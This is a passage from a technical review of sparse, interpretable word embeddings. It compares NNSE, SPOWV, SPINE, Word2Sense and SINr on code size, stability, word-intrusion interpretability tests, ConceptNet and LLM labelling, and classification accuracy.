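The drop from 92% to 72% is too large to be due to chance, since each figure appears to rest on about 300 questions. Murphy and colleagues do not explain it. Finer dimensions may capture distinctions that people find hard to see. A random sample from the 1,000-dimensional model included "nosy, averse, leery, unsympathetic, snotty", which all describe unfriendly or reluctant people but do not form an obvious group. Stopping at 300 dimensions may reduce performance only modestly, because NNSE and SVD did about equally well in a separate comparison at that size.

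For SPOWV, Faruqui and colleagues tried codes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 times the length of the GloVe vectors. Average accuracy rose up to ten times the length, or 3,000 dimensions, and then began to fall. The best factor was not always ten, however. For the 48-dimensional multilingual vectors, they chose a factor of 20 by tuning on word similarity. They did not test whether length affected how interpretable the codes were.

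Subramanian and colleagues found that SPINE was more interpretable with 2,000 or more units, but much less accurate on downstream tasks. With 500 units, it was less interpretable than with 1,000. They give no figures for either result.

These findings do not give a single rule for choosing the number of dimensions. NNSE became less readable when it went from 300 to 1,000 dimensions, while SPINE became more readable from 1,000 to 2,000. SPOWV gained accuracy up to 3,000 dimensions from the same kind of 300-dimensional input that SPINE used. SPINE's encoder may explain part of the difference between SPINE and SPOWV, because adding units makes the atoms overlap more, and the encoder probably handles overlapping atoms less well than SPOWV's search does.

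### Why one-hot codes are the limiting case

Subramanian and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, there could be as many dimensions as words. Each word could then have its own dimension, with "pear" as (1, 0, 0, …) and "plum" as (0, 1, 0, …). These vectors are called one-hot codes.

One-hot codes satisfy the training objectives almost perfectly, and only the limit on the number of dimensions rules them out. If each atom is the dense vector of one word, the reconstruction error is zero and every word needs only one active dimension. SPINE's two sparsity losses would also be zero, because all activations are 0 or 1 and the average activation of each unit is tiny.

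If each word had its own dimension, the codes would be useless for comparing words, because every pair of different words would have a cosine similarity of 0. "Awful" would be no closer to "dreadful" than to "pear", and a classifier could not apply what it learned about one word to another. Each dimension would be easy to read because it would stand for one word, but an intrusion test could not be run on it, since the test needs four or five top words and only one word would have a nonzero value.

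Arora and colleagues therefore keep the number of atoms far below the number of words, so that many words use a typical atom. They also describe another extreme, in which there are few atoms and each word may use only one. Sparse coding then becomes ordinary clustering, with every word in a single group. In useful codes, which lie between these extremes, words combine several dimensions and share them with many other words.

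### How many dimensions are active

The last column of this table is a rough estimate of how many active dimensions two unrelated words share. If each word's k active dimensions were chosen at random from K, two words would share k²/K of them on average.

| Codes | Dimensions | Active per word | What the number is | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD, as run by Arora and colleagues | about 2,000 | 5 | exact limit | 0.01 |
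| NNSE | 1,000 | 51 | average | 2.6 |
| Word2Sense | about 2,250 | 75 | exact limit | 2.5 |
| SPINE | 1,000 | 150 | soft target | 23 |
| SPOWV from GloVe | 3,000 | 270 | average | 24 |

Only K-SVD and Word2Sense limit the number of active dimensions for every word. The NNSE and SPOWV averages result from a penalty, so individual words can have many more or far fewer active dimensions. SPINE's 150 is a target for total activation, so more than 150 units can be active.

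A fixed limit on atoms per word is the same however many senses a word has. Arora and colleagues also let the limit vary, for example with a word's frequency, but the results were no better than with five atoms for every word.

Limiting the number of active dimensions can reduce accuracy on some tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues tested Word2Sense on entailment, which means deciding whether one word covers everything another describes, as "animal" covers "dog". Average precision was 0.751 with the limit of 75 and 0.791 without it. They do not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that a general word like "animal" has small values on many senses, and these values help show that it covers the narrower word.

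The percentage of zeros is a poor guide to the number of active dimensions. The SPINE codes that Guillot and colleagues trained were 95% zeros, compared with a target of about 85% in the original. But they had 4,460 or 8,454 dimensions, so the average word had about 220 or 420 active ones, compared with about 150 in the original.

### Cutting codes down to ten dimensions

Guillot and colleagues argue that a person should be able to make sense of a word's whole code, and not just each dimension. They call this vector-level interpretability. They aim for about ten active dimensions because feature norming studies and short-term memory experiments both suggest that people can handle roughly ten features at once.

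The method is simple. After training, they keep the k largest values in each code and set the rest to zero, with k between 250 and 10. They applied it to SPINE, SINr and, as a control, ordinary word2vec, where they kept the values furthest from zero. They trained the models on the British National Corpus and on a smaller American corpus, then compared the similarity of the codes with human ratings. These are the correlations on the British corpus before any cutting, averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

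| Test set | word2vec | SPINE | SINr |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 0.72 (0.002) | 0.65 (0.006) | 0.66 (0.0006) |
| WS-353 | 0.65 (0.005) | 0.57 (0.01) | 0.62 (0.002) |
| SCWS | 0.57 (0.002) | 0.60 (0.004) | 0.54 (0.001) |

All three models kept scores comparable to these with as few as 50 active dimensions, and SINr's scores improved. Guillot and colleagues suggest that cutting active dimensions removes noise from SINr, which is plausible because many of its small values come from a single link between two words.

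With only ten active dimensions per word, scores fell for all the models, most for word2vec. SPINE and SINr still kept a significant part of the information. Guillot and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the exact size of the drop is not known. Some drop is likely with so few active dimensions, because many pairs of words share none. The similarity of each such pair is exactly 0, so the codes can't show which of these pairs are more closely related.

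Leaving fewer dimensions active per word also makes each dimension easier to inspect. If each of 58,687 words has ten active dimensions out of 8,454, the average dimension is active for only about 70 words, so a person could read the whole list.

Guillot and colleagues then replaced every remaining value with 1. SPINE and SINr lost some accuracy, more on the American corpus than on the British one, but their scores stayed in the same range, whereas word2vec's fell sharply. If each word keeps 250 of 300 dimensions, any two words must share at least 200 of them, so every pair has a binary similarity of at least 0.8. Replacing values with 1 also removes the difference between positive and negative values.

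Binary codes generally did better after cutting, and scored best with 100 or 50 active dimensions. In a long binary code, hundreds of very weak values count as much as the few strong ones, and cutting removes the weakest first. It is therefore better to cut a code before converting its values to binary.

Guillot and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people to interpret the shortened codes, so the claim that ten dimensions are easier to understand than 50, though reasonable, rests only on the psychology of memory. They also measured only word similarity, and downstream tasks might need more active dimensions.

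### Would a second run find the same dimensions?

An interpretation of a dimension is much less useful if the dimension disappears when someone retrains the model. The standard deviations in the table above don't measure whether this happens, because similarity scores depend only on the angles between codes. Two runs can therefore have identical scores and completely different dimensions.

The direct evidence is mixed. Xia and Zhu found a 7% overlap between two SPINE runs, but this figure is hard to interpret because they do not explain how they matched the dimensions. The order of the dimensions is arbitrary, so if they matched them by position, even two runs with the same set of dimensions would show almost no overlap.

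Arora and colleagues ran K-SVD from different random starts and found largely the same atoms, though they do not say what fraction reappeared. In a separate study from the one on cutting codes, Prouteau and colleagues compared SINr's communities across ten runs and found little change. None of the studies discussed here reports such a test for NNSE or SPOWV.

To test stability between two runs, one can compute the cosine similarity between every atom in one run and every atom in the other, pair the atoms one to one, and count the pairs above a threshold. If the dense vectors also changed between runs, their axes no longer match, so one should correlate the dimensions' values across the vocabulary instead. A threshold of 0.7 is common in work on language models. Arora and colleagues found that their topic vectors looked alike to people above about 0.85 and quite different below 0.5, so pairs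 near 0.7 are worth checking by reading their top words.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Under certain conditions, a vector has only one sufficiently sparse code. These conditions are simpler when the dictionary D is known. Suppose two codes a and b each have at most k active dimensions and rebuild the same vector. Then D(a − b) = 0, and a − b has at most 2k active dimensions. If every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only when every weight is zero, then a and b must be the same code.

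At most 300 vectors can be independent in a 300-dimensional space, so for GloVe or word2vec input of that size, the argument works only with up to 150 active dimensions per word. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives a related condition from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The input length must exceed a constant times k log(K/k), where K is the number of dimensions in the code and k is the number active. The table applies both conditions, using natural logarithms and leaving out the unknown constant, so the last column is only a rough guide.

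| Codes | Input length | 2k | k log(K/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD | 300 | 10 | 30 |
| NNSE | 2,000 | 102 | 152 |
| SPINE | 300 | 300 | 285 |
| SPOWV from GloVe | 300 | 540 | 650 |

K-SVD and NNSE are well within the limits, and SPINE is right at the edge. SPOWV is far outside, so many different codes could rebuild the same GloVe vector equally well. Its penalty still picks one of them, but this kind of guarantee doesn't apply.

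When the dictionary is unknown too, as it is for all these methods, uniqueness requires more. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, build on earlier theorems and assume non-negative codes and atoms of length one. Their conditions are roughly these:

- Every input is exactly a weighted sum of at most k atoms.
- No combination of up to 2k atoms comes close to cancelling out. Near-duplicate atoms violate this condition.
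- The inputs are varied enough. For every possible set of k atoms, the inputs that use only those atoms must not fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces, such as lines or planes.

If these conditions hold, the dictionary is unique except for the order of its atoms. Peng and colleagues also prove that no other exact dictionary can use fewer active atoms per input, and that any exact dictionary with fewer atoms needs at least 2k active atoms for some inputs.

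Word vectors can't meet all these conditions. Reconstruction is never exact in practice. The third condition also fails for any finite vocabulary, because each word lies on a line through the origin, so 20,000 words fit on 20,000 lines. Even a looser version would be hard to meet, since most possible sets of five atoms will never occur in a real word.

A second theorem by Peng and colleagues is closer to practice because it allows some reconstruction error and a dictionary too small to hold every atom. Such a dictionary should still recover the most common atoms if the number of active dimensions is appropriate and no two atoms always occur together. Larger dictionaries should keep these atoms and add rarer ones.

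They tested this prediction with sparse autoencoders trained on vectors for 90 million texts from two large embedding models. About 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 atoms. When they trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the atoms matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a method closely related to SVD. More common features were more likely to persist.

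The experiments also show why the number of dimensions and the number left active should be chosen together. One feature, for text starting with the letter "a", became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again at the largest sizes. This pattern disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active dimensions as the largest. A feature that seems to break up in a larger dictionary may therefore mean that the limit on active dimensions is too low.

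These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to word codes. SPINE learned from 15,000 words rather than 90 million texts, so it had far less evidence for each dimension. The encoder is also a problem. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that simple sparse autoencoders can't recover codes optimally, even when sparse coding could. They suggest this may be why autoencoders often find different features in different runs, despite the theorems.

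### A procedure for choosing settings

1. Decide how people will use the codes. If they need to read whole codes, aim for about ten active dimensions per word. If they will only look at a word's strongest dimensions, 50 to 100 is a reasonable starting point.
2. Start with a size that has worked before: 300 to 1,000 dimensions for NNSE, 1,000 for SPINE, or ten times the input length for SPOWV. Also try about half and twice that size.
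3. At each size, adjust the penalty or limit until the number of active dimensions is about the same. Count them separately for common words, and do not rely on the percentage of zeros.
4. Set the largest loss of accuracy you can accept on your own task, then choose the most readable codes within it. Write the limit down so that others can repeat the choice.
5. Cut the codes to their 100, 50 and 10 largest values, and measure accuracy each time. Keep the shortest version that is still accurate enough.
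6. Train again from a different random start and match the dimensions. Base conclusions only on those that reappear, and publish the codes along with the interpretation.

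## Testing whether people can make sense of the dimensions

Researchers usually measure the readability of codes by intrusion precision, the share of tested dimensions in which people find the intruder. Scores in the main English studies range from 23% to 92%, but they are hard to compare because the researchers showed their judges different numbers of words, chose the dimensions in different ways and treated ties differently.

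### The scores compared with guessing

The last column of this table rescales each score so that 0 means the judges did no better than guessing and 100 means they found every intruder.

| Test | Vectors | Score | Guessing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | SVD, 50 dimensions | 27.67% | 17% | 13 |
| | SVD, 300 dimensions | 46.33% | 17% | 36 |
| | SVD, 1,000 dimensions | 44% | 17% | 33 |
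| | NNSE, 50 dimensions | 85.67% | 17% | 83 |
| | NNSE, 300 dimensions | 92.33% | 17% | 91 |
| | NNSE, 1,000 dimensions | 72% | 17% | 66 |
| Faruqui and colleagues | four dense embeddings | 57% | 20% | 46 |
| | SPOWV from the same four | 71% | 20% | 64 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 22.97% | 20% | 4 |
| | SPOWV from GloVe | 28.18% | 20% | 10 |
| | SPINE from GloVe | 68.35% | 20% | 60 |
| | word2vec | 26.08% | 20% | 8 |
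| | SPOWV from word2vec | 41.75% | 20% | 27 |
| | SPINE from word2vec | 74.83% | 20% | 69 |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Word2Sense | 75.3% | 10% | 72 |

Murphy and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk one cent per answer. NNSE beat SVD by a wide margin at every size. Each of the six scores equals a whole number of correct answers out of 300. For the 50-dimension models, that implies about six questions per dimension, although the paper describes one.

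Dense GloVe vectors scored no better than guessing, which would usually get between 15% and 25% on 300 questions with five words each. Word2vec scored just outside that range. SVD did clearly better than guessing at all three sizes. It may have done better than the other two because it orders its axes by how much of the data they account for, while GloVe and word2vec leave theirs in an arbitrary orientation. But the two tests also used different text, vocabularies and judges.

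After rescaling, NNSE with 1,000 dimensions scores about the same as SPINE. The tests are still not equally hard, because the judges of NNSE saw five related words instead of four, which gave them more evidence of a theme.

### Ties and borrowed scores

The chance level in the last row is 10% because Panigrahi and colleagues counted a question as a failure when the three judges chose three different words. Subramanian and colleagues instead picked one of the three answers at random, which leaves the chance level at 20%. Under the stricter rule, judges who guess succeed only if at least two of the three choose the intruder, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

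Panigrahi and colleagues tested only Word2Sense, with 30 judges who answered 30 questions each. They copied the scores for word2vec, SPOWV and SPINE from the SPINE paper, so different people judged those methods, under different rules. On 10.9% of the Word2Sense questions, all three judges gave different answers, and the test counted these questions as wrong. Picking one of the three answers at random would have been right at most a third of the time, which would have raised the score from 75.3% to 79% at most. If SPINE's test had also counted such questions as wrong, its score of 74.83% would have fallen to about 72% at the lowest.

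Under either rule, Word2Sense leads SPINE by at most about four points. With 300 questions per method, a gap of up to seven points could easily be due to chance, so these tests do not show which method's dimensions are easier to understand.

### Judges can agree on the wrong word

The two papers also report how often the judges agreed with one another. The first row is what three people would produce by guessing.

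| Vectors | At least two agree | All three agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 52% | 4% | 20% |
| GloVe | 76% | 22% | 23% |
| SPOWV from GloVe | 74% | 21% | 28% |
| SPINE from GloVe | 83% | 47% | 68% |
| word2vec | 77% | 18% | 26% |
| SPOWV from word2vec | 79% | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE from word2vec | 91% | 48% | 75% |
| Word2Sense | 89% | 59% | 75% |

With GloVe, judges agreed with each other far more often than they would have by guessing, but the word they agreed on was usually not the intruder. The top words of a dense dimension often include one that doesn't fit with the others. For example, one GloVe dimension has "nhl, writer, writers, drama" at the top, and many people would pick "nhl" whatever the fifth word was. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence that a dimension has a theme.

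In the SPOWV paper, Faruqui and colleagues mistakenly write that agreement between judges rose substantially, from 57% to 71%. Those figures are for accuracy. Agreement rose from 70% to 77%, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. The mistake matters because the accuracy figures are the ones that support their claim about interpretability.

### Why SPOWV scored 71% in one test and 28% in another

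On word intrusion tests, SPOWV scored 71% in its own paper, but in the SPINE paper it scored only 28.18% when built from GloVe vectors and 41.75% when built from word2vec vectors. Both tests showed people four of a dimension's top words and one intruder, but they differed in almost every other way.

| | Faruqui and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions tested | the 25 with the highest variance, per embedding | 300 chosen at random |
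| Input vectors | GloVe, skip-gram, document-context and multilingual, pooled | GloVe and word2vec, separately |
| Code length | 500 to 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Judges | the same three people throughout | Mechanical Turk workers, three per question |
| Score | average of the three judges | majority answer |

The scoring rule can't explain the drop, because if individual judges are right 71% of the time, their majority answer should normally be right at least as often.

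The dense vectors also did much worse in the second test, scoring 23% and 26% instead of 57%. SPOWV's settings can't affect the dense vectors, so some of the difference must come from the choice of dimensions, the input vectors or the judges. SPOWV's lead over the dense vectors changed less than its score did. The lead was 14 points in the first test, and in the second it was 16 points with word2vec and 5 with GloVe.

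The choice of dimensions may also have favoured SPOWV in its own paper. A dimension with high variance has large values for some words, which may make it easier to read than average, though neither paper tests this. The 25 tested dimensions were about half of those in the two shortest dense embeddings (50 and 48 dimensions) but less than 1% of those in SPOWV's 3,000-dimensional codes, so the judges saw a much more selective sample of the sparse codes. There were also only 100 questions for each kind of vector, so the 14-point gain has a margin of error of about 10 points.

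Subramanian and colleagues shortened SPOWV's codes without tuning it again, which probably explains another part of the gap. They may also have run its non-negative variant, while the first test used the main one. In Templeton's later test for *Word Equations*, SPOWV scored 77% and the dense fastText vectors scored 31%, so SPOWV can still score well on a test in which dense vectors do badly.

The published results are not enough to separate the remaining causes. That would require showing the same judges both random and high-variance dimensions from SPOWV codes of both lengths, made from the same input. The SPINE paper's own comparison of SPINE with SPOWV avoids most of these problems because both methods had the same input, code length, sampling and type of judge. Its main weakness is that only SPINE's settings were chosen for coherence.

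### French news and rare words

The English tests used fairly frequent words. In *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022) tested SPINE and SINr on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, about 20 times as many as in the SPINE paper. They write that they chose SPINE as their baseline because it had beaten both SPOWV and NNSE on the intrusion test, but Subramanian and colleagues did not test NNSE in the SPINE paper.

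The judges, 19 master's students in language technology, saw three top words and an intruder, such as "Intel, microprocessor, processor, keep" (translated), so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. They could pick one word as the intruder, mark words as possible intruders, or rule words out. The rows below are calculated from the paper's cumulative figures.

| Answer | SPINE | SINr, 22,807 dimensions | SINr, 4,708 dimensions |
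|---|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder | 36% | 31% | 35% |
| Hesitated between the intruder and another word | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Thought all four words belonged together | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Chose a wrong word | 14% | 18% | 12% |
| Hesitated between two wrong words | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Saw no connection between the words | 19% | 14% | 15% |

SPINE scored 36%, down from 75% in English, partly because the judges did not have to pick a single word. If they had been forced to pick one, tossing a coin when they hesitated between two words and guessing when they saw no intruder or no connection, SPINE would have scored about 51%, and the two versions of SINr about 47% and 52%.

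Prouteau and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to the large vocabulary, which puts rarer words at the top of each dimension. That is plausible, but they also used three top words instead of four, which gives less evidence of a theme, and counted individual answers instead of majorities. They kept the settings that Subramanian and colleagues had tuned for English, 1,000 dimensions and a target activation of 0.15. With these settings, a SPINE dimension would cover about 48,000 words of the French vocabulary, compared with about 2,250 of the 15,000 English training words.

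The comparison between SPINE and SINr is also slightly uneven, because Prouteau and colleagues picked SPINE's dimensions at random but were more likely to pick SINr dimensions that are active for many words. In any case, the models differ by only a few points, which is too little to matter.

The third row of the table suggests that a random intruder sometimes fits the dimension, so the judges fail to spot it even though the dimension makes sense. This happened most often with the larger SINr model. Prouteau and colleagues suggest that many of its 22,807 dimensions overlap in meaning, so a top word of one dimension may also fit another.

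### Medical categories instead of judges

Samadi and colleagues tested their biomedical vectors using the UMLS Metathesaurus, a large medical dictionary that sorts terms into categories. They did not run an intrusion test because it was too hard to find enough people with medical knowledge. About half of their 20,000 words were in the Metathesaurus. They excluded very small and very large categories, which left 93 with an average of 62 words each.

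They scored each dimension as follows:

1. Take a category with n words, and list the n words with the highest values in the dimension. (A setting can make this list a whole number of times longer.)
2. Work out what percentage of the category's words are on the list. If 11 of 62 words are there, the percentage is 17.7.
3. Do the same for the words with the lowest values, and keep the better result.
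4. Repeat this for all 93 categories. The dimension's score is its highest percentage.

| Input | Dense vectors | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 8.6 | 9.9 | 18.1 |
| Skip-gram | 9.6 | 12.3 | 16.7 |

These are averages over all the dimensions, so the choice of sample can't have affected them. The methods rank in the same order as in the SPINE paper, and SPOWV is again only slightly ahead of dense vectors.

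The absolute values are harder to interpret. Each score is the highest across 93 categories and both ends of the dimension, so even a random ordering of the words would score above zero, and the paper gives no such baseline. But a dimension about diabetes drugs alone would score badly against a category containing all kinds of drugs, even though a doctor would find it easy to interpret. The top words of a dimension give a more direct impression of whether it makes sense. In SPINE embeddings made from GloVe vectors, the strongest dimension for "insulin" has the top words "rosiglitazone, hyperinsulinemia, igf, hyperglycemia, pioglitazone", all of which relate to insulin or diabetes. In SPOWV embeddings made from GloVe vectors, it has "influencing, lobes, macrovascular, abiotic, hydatid".

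### Below the top words

A typical SPINE dimension has roughly 2,250 active words, and an intrusion test shows judges the top four, which is less than 0.2% of them. The intruder is nearly always an inactive word, because almost all values in the bottom half of a sparse, non-negative dimension are zero. The judges therefore never see the words with middling values, which make up most of the active words.

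Trifonov and colleagues tested codes for whole sentences, and looked beyond the sentences with the highest values in each dimension. They measured coherence without human judges, by how close the words of different sentences are in meaning. For each dimension, they did this among the ten sentences with the highest values, then among ten random sentences from all those for which the dimension was active. Scores closer to zero are better. Each sparse method in the table leaves 15 dimensions active per sentence.

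| Codes | Captions, top ten | Captions, random active | Film dialogue, top ten | Film dialogue, random active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | −3.00 | −3.12 | −1.85 | −2.02 |
| K-SVD | −2.86 | −3.06 | −1.88 | −1.98 |
| Network that keeps the 15 largest values | −2.86 | −3.01 | −1.76 | −1.98 |

Random pairs of sentences scored −3.12 for the captions and −2.06 for the dialogue. The random active sentences were therefore only slightly more alike than random pairs, and most of the coherence was in the top ten. With Sparsemax on film dialogue, the random active sentences were more alike than the top ten, so the top ten did not represent the other active sentences well.

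The top-ten scores are not very high either. Trifonov and colleagues found that captions with related subjects usually score between −2.8 and −2.2. One clear dimension, for people, animals and things lying on something, scored −2.32. The best average across dimensions for captions came from the network when it kept the 20 largest values, and at −2.85 it was just below that range.

Sentences vary more than words, so word codes may be easier to interpret than these results suggest. But it would be easy to check a word code the same way, by drawing some test words at random from all the active words of a dimension instead of only from those with the highest values.

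### Readable dimensions, unreadable words

The intrusion test also says nothing about whether the dimensions of a word describe that word. When Subramanian and colleagues made SPINE codes from GloVe, the three strongest dimensions for "mathematics" were these:

- sciences, honorary, faculty, chemistry, bachelor
- university, professor, graduate, degree, bachelor
- mathematical, equations, theory, quantum

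All three lists make sense, and people would probably spot an intruder in each. But the first two are nearly the same, and both are more about universities than mathematics. Because the test scores each dimension separately, a code with many duplicate dimensions can get a perfect score.

A coherent dimension can also be hard to interpret as part of a word's code. In SPOWV codes made from GloVe, one of the strongest dimensions for "remote" has the top words "haiti, liberia, rwanda, envoy, bhutan". Most of these are countries, but a reader could not easily say what they contribute to the meaning of "remote". The SPINE code for "remote", made from word2vec, is easier to interpret because it includes a dimension about villages and another with "button, buttons, click", which fits a remote control.

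One could test whole codes by showing people a word's strongest dimensions and asking them to pick the word from a short list. None of the intrusion tests above did this. The closest was the test of CNNSE, in which people chose the dimension that better described a phrase.

### Checking dimensions against ConceptNet

With a knowledge base, researchers can check many more words than people could read. Balogh, Berend and colleagues, in *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings* (2020), used ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts such as "a lemon is sour". They turned GloVe vectors into non-negative codes with 1,000 dimensions, about 53 of them active for each word. They then looked for the concept that best matched each dimension.

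For a dimension b and a concept c, they calculated

NPPMI(c, b) = max( 0, ln[ P(c, b) / (P(c) · P(b)) ] / −ln P(c, b) )

where P(b) is the share of words for which the dimension is active, P(c) is the share of words that ConceptNet links to the concept, and P(c, b) is the share to which both apply. This is PMI on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means that the two always go together. Suppose a dimension is active for 2,500 of 50,000 words and ConceptNet links 100 words to "farm". By chance, five of these 100 words would be active in the dimension. If 40 are, the PMI is ln 8 = 2.08, and dividing by −ln 0.0008 = 7.13 gives 0.29. The concept with the highest value becomes the dimension's label.

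Every active word counts equally in this calculation, so the label doesn't depend only on the words with the highest values. To test the labels, Balogh and colleagues held back 40% of the words linked to each concept. For the average concept that became a label, about half of the held-back words were active in a dimension with that label. A single dimension is active for about 5% of words, so this is far more than chance, although several dimensions can share a label, which raises the share expected by chance.

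The labels did much worse when precision also counted. A score that combined recall on the held-back words with precision among each dimension's top 50 words was about 0.1 out of 1. This was partly because ConceptNet has gaps. One set of codes had a dimension labelled "car" with the top words "tesla, roadster, musk, electric, volt". A person can see the connection, but ConceptNet does not link most of these words to cars. Other labels were wrong. A dimension with "porgy, tchaikovsky, bluebeard, falstaff, ariadne" got the label "Greek mythology", though it is evidently about opera. In *Post-ACL notes on the interpretability of sparse word representations*, a dimension with "coal, oil, food, cotton, grain" has the label for things found in a house.

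Balogh and colleagues also measured how many links in ConceptNet separate a dimension's top ten words from one another, and compared this with ten random words that had a value of zero in that dimension. In a dimension with Chinese cities at the top, the average path was 1.84 links, against 3.40 for the zero-value words. Across three ways of building the dictionary, the top words were closer together than the random ones in 66% to 73% of dimensions, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

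Ambiguous words can make short paths misleading. One path connects "trad", a kind of music, to "volcanologist" through "rock". Dimensions with shorter paths tended to have better labels, with correlations of about −0.5 to −0.6. But both measures depend on ConceptNet, so gaps in ConceptNet affect both. Balogh and colleagues did not test dense vectors, so their results do not show how much sparsity helped.

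### Labels written by language models

Recent work applies sparse autoencoders to vectors for whole sentences and documents, and uses language models to label the resulting dimensions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, turned 1,024-dimensional sentence vectors into 12,288-dimensional codes with 32 active dimensions per sentence. They gave GPT-4o-mini the ten sentences with the highest values in a dimension and prompted it to label the dimension or report that the sentences had nothing in common. It labelled most of the dimensions they submitted, but they had first selected those that overlapped least with others.

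Some labels are very specific, such as "Reference to Number 21". Others show that the items in a list can have something in common without sharing a single meaning. One dimension responds to "Rosetta" and "Rosemont", which have similar spellings but little else in common. Another combines the football club Ajax, a ship called HMS Ajax and the Greek hero. Because the labels are based on only the top ten sentences, they don't show whether lower-ranked items fit the same pattern, and intrusion tests have the same limitation.

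Shin and Kim also checked labels by changing the codes. For a search query about updated safety guidelines for machine operators, they set the dimension labelled "Industrial Safety" to zero. The original top result, which was about safety, fell to ninth place, and sentences about rules and permits moved up. This is better evidence for a label than a plausible list, because the ranking changed as one would expect from the label. But the test covered only one dimension and one query, chosen as an illustration.

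Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, deal with the blind spot more directly. Their codes come from the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B, and a document's value on a dimension is the highest value among its tokens. A language model labelled about 61,500 dimensions, using ten random phrases that activate each dimension and ten that do not, so each label has to fit typical cases and exclude phrases that don't activate the dimension.

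They then tested whether the labels could describe known differences. One test compared film descriptions from different genres, and another compared answers written in different tones. For each comparison, they took the five dimensions whose frequency differed most and had GPT-5 rate the labels against the true difference, with 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For an "organised" tone, one of the top labels was about transitions between questions and answers in educational text.

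Before comparing the answers of different chatbots, Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the labels of the 200 dimensions that differed most, because some of the existing labels were bad. A language model then checked each answer for the property the label described. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other models. Unlike an intrusion test, this procedure tests a label on new text, but it relies on one language model to check the output of another.

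## Measuring accuracy on language tasks

Researchers test the accuracy of sparse codes mainly by using them as input to a classifier, or by comparing the similarity of two words' codes with human ratings of the words' similarity. Sparse codes tend to do better on the first kind of test, so it helps to consider the two separately.

### The usual tests

Faruqui and colleagues put together a set of classification tasks that the SPINE and Word2Sense papers also used.

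| Task | What the classifier decides | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 1,821 |
| Questions (TREC) | which of six types a question belongs to, such as location or person | 500 |
| Sports | whether a post is about baseball or hockey | 796 |
| Computers | whether a post is about IBM or Mac | 777 |
| Religion | whether a post is about atheism or Christianity | 717 |
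| Noun phrases | which words belong together, as in "local (phone company)" or "(blood pressure) medicine" | 2,227, by cross-validation |

For the first five tasks, the features of a text are the average of its word vectors. For noun phrases, they are the three word vectors placed end to end. Faruqui and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on these features. Averaging ignores word order, so "not good but bad" and "not bad but good" have the same features. The scores therefore compare word vectors within a very simple model and are far from the best that software can do on these tasks.

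Small differences are often due to chance. On 500 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

To measure word similarity, Faruqui and colleagues used the same rank correlation with human ratings as in tuning, but on SimLex-999 instead of WS-353. SimLex-999 ratings measure only similarity, so a related pair like "coffee" and "cup" should get a low rating.

### NNSE matches SVD

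Murphy and colleagues compared NNSE with SVD on five small tests, none of which uses a trained classifier. Two involve sorting nouns into categories (82 nouns in one, 402 in the other), two use pairs of words with similarity ratings (65 and 203 pairs), and one has 80 synonym questions from an English exam.

At 300 dimensions, NNSE and SVD did about equally well, and both did better than three other kinds of embedding. Murphy and colleagues point out that the other three might have done better with different settings. The best results NNSE and SVD achieved at any size were also similar.

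Murphy and colleagues found the same in a test on brain activity. They used fMRI scans of nine people thinking about the properties of 60 concrete concepts. For each person, they trained a linear regression to predict brain activity from the codes of 58 concepts, then predicted the activity for the remaining two. A prediction counted as correct if the two predicted images matched their own scans better than each other's. The best results of NNSE and SVD were almost identical, but brain data are so noisy that both may have reached the highest score possible.

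NNSE's codes were made from SVD vectors, so these results suggest that the recoding loses little of the vectors' information. Murphy and colleagues report the scores only as graphs, so small differences are hard to judge.

### SPOWV's gain of 4.2 points

Faruqui and colleagues report that SPOWV's codes score an average of 4.2 points higher than the dense vectors across six classification tasks and SimLex-999. The gain varies widely with the input vectors.

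| Input vectors | Input length | Code length | Dense | SPOWV | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 3.2 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 3,000 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 1.4 |
| Document context | 50 | 500 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 5.3 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 6.7 |

(The gain for GloVe is probably slightly larger, because the seven dense scores average 75.9 and not the printed 76.2.)

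People who use 300-dimensional vectors can therefore expect a gain of one to four points. The gain also depends on the task. Averaged over the four inputs, it was 9.3 points for questions and 8.3 for computers, but 2.4 for noun phrases and 0.5 for SimLex-999. The codes did better in all 24 classification comparisons, but on SimLex-999 they did better with two inputs and worse with the other two.

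Binary codes gained slightly more, 4.8 points on average.

### Is it the length of the code?

A longer code gives a linear classifier more weights to adjust, which may explain SPOWV's gains as it does those of Berend's sparse features and Templeton's word atoms.

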